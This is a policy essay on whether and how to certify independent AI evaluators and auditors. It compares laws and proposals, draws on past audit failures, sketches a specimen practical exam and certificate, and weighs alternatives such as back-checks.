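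The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is closer to the work of AI evaluators because it calls for outsiders to test models rather than check compliance. Signing is voluntary, but signatories with the most capable models agree to use independent external evaluators in addition to their own. These external evaluators need significant expertise in the relevant risk, skill and experience in testing models, and adequate information security.

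The code does not set up a body to approve evaluators, so the developer has to judge whether they are qualified. A developer can skip the external test if its model is similar to one already known to be safe enough, or if it searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 working days. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but a developer could use it to avoid outside testing by being too strict about qualifications.

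### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI. The four-point plan focuses on independent audits and internal controls. But it names no auditors and is not legally binding, as Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes. Desai, whose firm sells AI audits, asked in response who would audit the auditors.

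The companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the first deadlines on 3 December. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models by the end of the month and hire an external auditor to do the same. Companies that miss the deadline face no penalty. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January.

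The pledge sets no qualifications for the auditors. A company could meet it by hiring a specialist evaluation group, a large accounting firm or a start-up with no record in the field. Four weeks is also a short time to compare candidates, agree on access to unreleased models and check for conflicts of interest.

These appointments under the accord could also affect Illinois's audits, which begin a year later. A firm that has spent 2027 auditing a leading developer will be able to cite that work as demonstrated competence, even if nobody has checked its quality.

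| Instrument | Must anyone hire an auditor? | Competence | Independence | Who can discipline the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, large developers from 2028 | "Demonstrated competence", first judged by the developer | No financial interest or results-based fee | Nobody under the Act |
| California AB 1405 | No | Auditors judge their own teams | No compromising interests, and no job talks during the audit | The state agency, or the accountancy board for accountants |
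| California SB 813 | No | The agency judges applicants for IVO status | Freedom from the client's control, and no results-based fee | The state agency |
| Draft Great American AI Act | Yes, large developers twice a year | Federal licence | Rules to be set by the Center | The Center |
| EU code of practice | Yes, signatories, with exceptions | Expertise and experience, judged by the developer | Independent of the developer | No dedicated body |
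| White House accord | Yes, but only as a voluntary pledge | None stated | "External" | Nobody |

### Which should come first

For years, California's legislators heard that they could not require AI audits because there was no recognised profession to carry them out. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists four earlier bills whose audit requirements were later removed. One was SB 53, the state's main law on frontier developers. As of July 2026, California had no law requiring independent audits of AI systems.

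The California Chamber of Commerce and three other industry groups opposed AB 1405 in a letter that described the AI auditing field as "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to hold certificates proving their expertise, have clear standards to follow, and face legal consequences for misconduct. The Business Software Alliance told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that the field lacked comprehensive standards, rules of professional conduct and adequate resources. The alliance preferred other tools, such as impact assessments.

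Supporters drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, argued that people move into a new market once it exists and that the state could help them by keeping a register. TechEquity Action said that a new field needs structure and standards to grow.

If lawmakers wait for a profession to exist before they require audits, there will be little work for auditors, and few people will train to become one. The industry groups' opposition to AB 1405 was especially awkward because the bill did not require anyone to have an audit, and it would have started to supply the rules of conduct that the groups said were missing. But they could fairly reply that a register without a test of skill was not the certification they had asked for.

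The historical examples do not clearly support either side. Malackowski and Malackowski cite the American securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which they say built a profession around company audits. But states had been licensing public accountants since 1896, so Congress could draw on an existing profession. The Malackowskis also cite Underwriters Laboratories, which an insurance investigator founded in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products. Demand for its tests came mainly from insurers worried about fires, not from a law.

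One way out of the circle is to announce a requirement well before it takes effect. Illinois has given auditors almost 18 months to prepare. A developer in Illinois could use an auditor's IVO status in California as evidence of competence, but California's criteria for IVOs are due on 1 January 2028, the day Illinois's audit requirement begins. California's agency would have to finish the criteria early for the first auditors to have that status in time. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that California's laws were a first step toward a system with more required or expected audits.

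### New York City's experience

New York City was the first to create demand for AI auditors. Its Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools to choose among job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tools for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results.

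Under the city's rules, the auditor must be capable of impartial judgement and must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool. During the audit, the auditor may not work for the employer or the tool's vendor, or have a financial interest in either. The rules do not require any qualification, exam or registration.

Most of the required audit is arithmetic. If a tool selects 30 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, the women's selection rate is 80 percent of the men's. The auditor makes the same comparison between racial and ethnic groups, and between combinations of sex and race. The law sets no pass mark and does not require the auditor to check whether the tool picks good employees or puts disabled applicants at a disadvantage. A fixed calculation makes reports easier to compare, but it leaves a skilled auditor little room to do better than anyone else who can use a spreadsheet.

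For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed people who worked under the law. They found wide disagreement about who counted as a legitimate auditor and identified four roles that auditors played. Auditors also had great difficulty getting data from employers and vendors. The supporters of California's bill were therefore half right, because the law brought auditors into the market but the auditors did not settle on a common standard for who was qualified.

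In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audit reports from only 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall within its narrow definition and do not have to explain their decision.

The city did little to check whether companies complied. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. When the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies, they found at least 17 possible cases.

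The law's narrow scope and weak enforcement explain the shortage of published audits better than the auditors' lack of qualifications does. Illinois will probably avoid this problem, because its law covers only a few large developers and the attorney general can easily see which of them have not published a report. The problem is more likely in California, because its agency will also depend on complaints.

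## What a credential for AI evaluators could credibly certify

Illinois initially leaves developers to judge whether an AI auditor is qualified, and California has not yet written its criteria. A certifier that wanted to fill this gap would first have to decide what to certify.

### Six promises

| Promise | Evidence that would support it | What it belongs to | Could a certifier make it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
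| This person knows the methods | A written exam | A person | Yes |
| This person follows a code and can be struck off | Checks on real work, and a public record of complaints and expulsions | A person and their firm | Yes, if it checks the work |
| This person has no disclosed conflict of interest | A signed declaration, compared with ownership and employment records | A single engagement | Yes, but not on a lasting certificate |
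| This person can run a safe, sound test of a stated kind | A recent practical exam | A person | Yes, for some kinds of test |
| This person finds what is there | Planted faults and back-checks | Mostly a single engagement | Only as a score on planted faults |
| The system is safe | Test results, safeguards, monitoring in use and a decision about acceptable risk | One version of a system in a stated use | No |

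A credential's promise that its holders follow a code of conduct depends mainly on how well the certifier enforces it. Anyone can sign a code, so a client should ask how often the certifier checks its holders' work and how many it has expelled. A record with no expulsions could mean that all the holders are excellent or that the certifier hasn't checked their work.

An evaluator's conflicts of interest can change while a certificate is still valid. Someone with no stake in any developer in January may be negotiating for a job with one by June. A declaration of interests therefore belongs in the report on each engagement, where readers can compare it with the client's name.

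A certifier can credibly go as far as the fourth promise, because an examiner can build a test network, plant faults in it and watch what the candidate does. But the word "sound" needs care because, as Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) point out in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, someone can properly apply a method that cannot support the conclusion. They want evaluators to disclose when no reliable method exists for a question. A certifier should likewise refuse to examine people in methods that nobody has validated.

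The fifth promise goes too far because it covers faults that nobody planted. The number of these an evaluator finds also depends on the time and access the client allows. A certifier can report a holder's exam score, but it can't promise that the holder will find faults at the same rate in a real system.

The last promise can't attach to a person at all. Suppose an evaluator detects a dangerous ability in 80 percent of the models that have one and never raises a false alarm. If 5 percent of the models she tests have the ability, about 1 percent of those she clears are dangerous. If 60 percent have it, 23 percent of those she clears are dangerous, although she is just as skilled. In general, if *d* is the share of models that are dangerous and *s* the share of those that she detects, the dangerous share of the models she clears is

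*d*(1 − *s*) / (*d*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *d*).

An exam can provide evidence about *s*, but *d* depends on the models. Safety also depends on the safeguards around a model and on what people do with it after the evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to a particular version and use of a system and require a new review when the developer updates the model.

### The accreditation programme in *Frontier AI Auditing*

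Brundage and colleagues proposed a Frontier AI Auditor Accreditation Program in January 2026. Despite its name, it would certify people as well as accredit organisations.

The credential's foundational tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Holders could then add specialty endorsements, for example in capability evaluation, cybersecurity, biosecurity or alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended). A client could see that an auditor had qualified in cybersecurity but not in biosecurity. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) recommends similar modular tracks, drawing on interviews with 15 people who work in or around AI assurance.

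An organisation could earn accreditation through its certified staff and its quality management. Governments might require this accreditation when they buy AI services for sensitive uses. People without a credential could still do technical analysis on an audit, but in limited roles. Brundage and colleagues also want to train academic researchers, including graduate students, because many already have the technical skills and few other sources could supply auditors quickly.

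Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how far readers should trust an audit. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels. The programme rightly attaches the stronger assurances to the audit rather than to a person's credential.

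The proposed "auditor of auditors" would be a non-profit overseer modelled on the PCAOB. Governments would have final approval of its standards and could appoint and remove board members, many of whom would come from outside the AI and auditing industries. It could revoke auditors' credentials or fine them, and it might have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. As a non-profit, it could pay more than a government agency, which would help it compete with AI developers for staff.

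Brundage and colleagues want the overseer to get its funding from several sources. That would protect it from any one funder, but not from an industry whose members all want lenient audits. A compulsory levy like the one that funds the PCAOB would be safer, because developers could not withdraw their money after a harsh decision.

The small number of developers also complicates the rules on independence. In other fields, auditors may have to treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10 or 15 percent of their fees. Six companies signed the White House accord. An auditor that worked only for those six and earned the same amount from each would get almost 17 percent of its fees from every client. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, though an auditor could also take on clients outside frontier AI.

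Many experts also own shares in AI developers, and shares in a private company are hard to sell quickly. The proposal would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but would let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them.

### Anthropic's proposal

Anthropic (2026) addressed payment more directly in a policy framework released in June. It recommended that the law require large developers to use a qualified independent evaluator regularly. Governments would explore licensing evaluators and pay them from public money or a common industry fund. To stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators, agencies could rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones to developers at random, especially when the stakes are high.

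One enforcement option would let an agency treat the use of an unqualified or conflicted evaluator as a violation by the developer. The agency could then seek to stop the developer from releasing more models until the developer corrected the problem. Illinois's law gives developers no comparable reason to avoid a weak auditor.

Anthropic still pays its evaluator. In September, it announced that staff of the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the same announcement called pooled or government funding better.

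Anthropic can't set up a national fund by itself, so this is not simply hypocrisy. But the size of the investment suggests that Accenture could lose far more by offending Anthropic than any of its staff's certificates is worth. Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, so it benefits when they trust the models.

### How the proposals compare with past failures

| Failure elsewhere | *Frontier AI Auditing* | Anthropic's framework |
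|---|---|---|
| Exams for trial monitors preserved an untested habit | Keeps goals fixed and lets methods change | Calls for standards but leaves their content open |
| CREST's members had a stake in its exams | Puts outsiders on the overseer's board, but asks evaluators to start the accreditation programme | Would have governments explore licensing |
| Factories chose and paid their auditors | Proposes standard contracts and a search for other ways to pay | Proposes pooled or public funding and random assignment |
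| Nobody repeated the measurements in Gujarat's old system | Suggests repeating some audits | Relies on ratings |
| Suspending a large carbon verifier disrupted the market | Would train more auditors and track capacity | Would build government capacity to evaluate models |

The Gujarat experiment combined random assignment, central payment and back-checks. Anthropic's framework includes random assignment and central payment but lacks back-checks, which Brundage and colleagues suggest, though they leave payment for further research.

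Anthropic's example of a criterion for its ratings is the rigour of an evaluator's public reasoning, which readers can judge from a report. But an evaluator can reason carefully from tests that missed the most serious fault, so the ratings could also reward evaluations with poor tests. A rating that counted confirmed misses and false alarms would be more useful, though an agency would need back-checks to produce it.

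Neither proposal specifies a practical exam. Kalkar and colleagues suggest modelling a "Certified Evaluation Professional" credential on IAPP's AIGP, which has only a multiple-choice exam. They also make a much better suggestion, borrowed from forensic laboratories, to slip test cases into evaluators' ordinary work without telling them. Evaluators who are careful only when they know they are being tested would do badly on these cases.

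A licence wouldn't solve the payment problem by itself. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had official government status, but the banks whose securities they rated chose and paid them. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Fathom, which sponsored California's SB 813, predicts in *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* that licensed AI verifiers will instead compete in a "race to the top". This is plausible if buyers can tell which verifiers are rigorous and prefer them, but developers choosing their own verifier may not want a rigorous one.

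Small evaluation groups are especially exposed to this pressure. Tech Policy Press calls their funding "brittle and unsustainable" because many could come to depend directly on the companies whose products they assess. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a separate administrator collect the money and choose and pay the evaluator. Neither developers nor evaluators would sit on its governing body.

### A specimen certificate

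A narrow certificate for people who measure AI agents' hacking ability could read as follows.

> Maria Santos passed a practical examination on 10 May 2027 in measuring how well AI agents can break into computer networks. The examination used only isolated test networks. She found 41 of 50 planted faults and reported 4 faults that did not exist. This certificate expires on 10 May 2028. It is not an opinion on any AI system, developer or employer. The public register shows its current status and any disciplinary findings.

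The exam would last three days. On the first two, each eight hours long, candidates would look for 50 small faults in test environments, records of runs, graded answers and draft reports, which allows about 19 minutes per fault. Some of the materials would contain no faults. To pass, candidates would have to find at least 35 faults and raise no more than 10 false alarms. By the earlier calculation, this standard would keep out most mediocre candidates.

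On the third day, to bring the exam closer to the job, candidates would run a complete evaluation of an agent whose abilities the examiners already knew. They would choose the number of runs, supervise the agent and write a report. Two examiners would mark each report separately.

Some mistakes should fail a candidate whatever their total score, such as leaving the test network connected to the internet or letting an agent attack a system outside the agreed scope. Candidates could use AI tools, but the certifier would supply the same ones to everyone, so that nobody passed by paying for a better model.

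Even Santos's good score leaves a lot of uncertainty. The 95 percent interval for her detection rate runs from 69 to 90 percent, and it applies only to faults like those in the exam. A client would still learn more from a printed score than from the word "passed".

The certificate covers running tests. It would not qualify Santos to check whether a developer ran its own tests properly, which the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, calls a confirmatory assessment. That work would need a different exam, based more on records and interviews.

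To renew after a year, Santos would take a one-day exam with new faults to find and complete at least one blind test during her ordinary work. There are so few developers that a fake client would be hard to arrange, but her employer could let the certifier add a few altered records to a real project and remove them before she reported to the client. If a new kind of agent made part of the exam obsolete, the certifier could require holders to take a supplementary test within 90 days.

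The certifier would revoke the certificate if Santos:

- falsified results or concealed a conflict of interest
- knowingly ran a test without checking its isolation
- refused a back-check or failed to keep the records it required
- repeatedly described the certificate as covering more than it does

The certifier would publish each decision with its reasons. It would not revoke an evaluator's credential merely for missing a fault, because competent evaluators miss some. If a back-check showed that she had missed far more faults than her exam score suggested, the certifier would suspend her until she passed a new exam.

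The terms also need to bind employers. Santos's firm would have to keep the findings she signed, so that a back-checker could compare them with the report the client received. If a manager had deleted a serious finding, the firm would lose the right to mention the certificate in its marketing, but Santos would remain certified.

### How a marketing department could overstate it

| Where it appears | Wording | What has changed |
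|---|---|---|
| The firm's website | "Our certified AI safety experts" | One person's exam in one skill has become a team's expertise in all of AI safety |
| The developer's announcement | "Independently tested by certified experts" | Readers no longer learn what the test covered, or that the developer chose and paid the firm |
| The product page | "Certified safe" | The certificate appears to cover the product |

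Only the last claim is plainly false. A firm could defend the first by pointing out that Santos works there and has a certificate. Desai warns that customers may mistake findings from a narrow assessment for a broader endorsement, and the wording in the second row encourages that mistake.

Many people already assume that certificates cover products. Groves and colleagues cite a British survey in which 53 percent of respondents wrongly believed that AI tools must be certified before they reach the market. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. A misleading badge could do this by discouraging customers from asking what the evaluator tested.

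The certifier could require anyone who mentions the certificate to link to the register and include the sentence saying that the certificate is not an opinion on any system. It could enforce this against Santos and her firm through their contracts. The developer has no such contract, so the certifier would have to register the certificate's name as a trademark and be willing to sue over its misuse. That would be expensive, and the certifier could also lose business by suing a developer whose staff and contractors take the exam.

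### Whether it is too early

The strength of the case for waiting depends on what the certificate covers. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) says it may be premature to create a regulated body and a professional standard. It also warns that certifying assurance processes could wrongly imply agreement about best practice. In support of this caution, Davis and colleagues found that fewer than 5 percent of the publications in their review of AI audits referred to an established standard or certification.

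The people Groves and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether a flawed standard is better than none. Some thought it would create momentum, while others feared that using it even temporarily would turn assurance into a symbolic exercise. Clinical trial monitoring supports the second group's concern, since checking every value remained standard practice for years without good evidence for it.

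Some parts of the job are settled enough to test in an exam. After today's models are obsolete, evaluators will still need to isolate dangerous tests, get permission, calculate uncertainty and report what they did. The specimen exam concentrates on these tasks and leaves out unsettled ones, such as telling whether a model has recognised that it is being tested.

The British government judged that certifying or registering people was more promising in the near term than certifying processes or accrediting firms. The trade association techUK reports that a consortium launched in June 2026 will spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a study of the information that assurance providers need. Certification would come later. This order makes sense, but a skills framework based only on what practitioners say they do can preserve untested habits. The consortium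 could run small practical exams at the same time, without awarding a title, to find out which skills it can measure.

### Who would be shut out

A credential could exclude some of the people most likely to notice what the profession has missed. Kalkar and colleagues report concern about a "monoculture", because many evaluators share social circles and ideas about AI risk with developers' employees. If these evaluators wrote the exam, newcomers might have to learn the same ideas before anyone listened to their own.

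Experienced evaluators might stay away for a different reason. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees said that people already doing the work don't need another certificate. If experienced evaluators all ignored the certificate, employers might see it as a sign of inexperience. A certifier could respond by inviting well-known evaluators to take the exam and publishing their scores, including the poor ones, but it should not give them the certificate unless they pass.

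Infrastructure is often the bigger obstacle for evaluators in poorer countries. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* describes a 2025 joint exercise in which Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the testing, and there is no record that Kenya ran any of the models. The paper also examines 12 African evaluation projects and finds that teams that designed an evaluation without controlling its computing power, model access and funding were at most partly independent.

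A certificate would not give these teams computers or access to models, and a fee in dollars could add another barrier. The certifier could at least host the exam environment online, so candidates would need only an ordinary laptop, and set fees according to local incomes. It would also need examiners and test materials in languages besides English.

Nobody should need a certificate to report a fault. If a student can show a repeatable way to make a model help with an attack, the developer can check the result without knowing the student's qualifications. A credential is most useful when others can't easily repeat the work, or when a mistake could cause harm before anyone notices. Governments could therefore require certification for people who run dangerous tests on unreleased models, while accepting evidence from anyone.

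### Access and automation

Developers' control over access probably matters more than evaluators' qualifications. An excellent evaluator who has two days and a public chatbot will learn less than an average one who has a month and can examine the model's training. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report it.

A certificate could help evaluators get access a little, because a developer can more safely open a dangerous model to someone who has shown that they can isolate a test. But a developer could use the certificate as an excuse to turn away critics who lack one, so lawmakers would have to guarantee access separately. Brundage and colleagues also want every audit report to state what the audit left out and why, including any access the company refused. Readers could then see when a certified evaluator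 had too little to work with.

The spread of automated testing weakens the case for a certificate that lasts decades more than the case for one that lasts a year. People still have to authorise the tests, decide when to stop them and take responsibility for the report, and a certifier can examine candidates on those decisions.

The certifier could also examine the AI tools. Software can work through far more planted faults than a person can, so its detection rate can be estimated more precisely. If a tool found 800 of 1,000 independent faults, the 95 percent confidence interval for its detection rate would be about 77 to 82 percent. The certifier would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the underlying model.

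If most evaluators used the same tool, however, they might all miss the same faults, and a second evaluator who used it for a back-check could confirm a false result. Back-checkers should use different tools, preferably ones that the developer under examination did not supply.

### Alternatives to a certificate

| Alternative | What it can show or change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public track records | What an evaluator has found and missed in real work | Newcomers have none, and missed faults may stay hidden |
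| Back-checks | Whether a particular result holds up | They need a second team with the same access |
| Peer review | Whether the reasoning supports the conclusion | Reviewers may be friends, rivals or future colleagues |
| Assigned auditors | Removes the reward for leniency toward a client | The pool of qualified evaluators is small |
| Liability | Makes careless work expensive | Small firms can't pay large claims and may avoid risky systems |

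Track records would help buyers most if evaluators published their unsuccessful searches as well as their discoveries. Someone would also have to update the record when a fault came to light later. Brundage and colleagues recommend paying independent groups to report at least quarterly on the quality of audits, including how often auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Agreement alone isn't enough to show that an audit is good, because auditors can share a blind spot.

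Peer review is cheaper than repeating a test. It works well for finding gaps in an argument, such as those METR found in Anthropic's risk reports, but not for finding faults the evaluator missed. For disputes, Kalkar and colleagues propose a panel of evaluators who took no part in the original work, paid from a reserve in the common fund.

Assignment works better as the number of evaluators grows. With only three qualified firms, each would evaluate the same developer about every third time. A firm might still go easy on a developer that could hire it for other work, so Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate.

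Brundage and colleagues worry that liability could drive good evaluators away from the most dangerous systems, because an accident could cost far more than the audit fee. A developer might also sue over an unfavourable report. They suggest legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, but want to ensure that at least one of them, the auditor or the developer, has to pay for harm. A certificate could help a court decide whether an evaluator knew the established practice, though not whether they followed it.

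Back-checks need not be very expensive. If each cost half as much as the original evaluation and covered one engagement in five, they would add 10 percent to the total cost of evaluations. The fund or agency that paid for them would also need the power to make developers preserve each tested model and give the second team access to it.

A government with money for only one of these should start with back-checks. Track records are unreliable until someone checks them, injured people can't sue over faults that nobody has found, and a certifier can't revoke a certificate for bad work it doesn't know about. Within a few years, back-checks would also produce a record of whether certificate holders miss fewer faults than other people. Certifiers in other professions have rarely had such a record.
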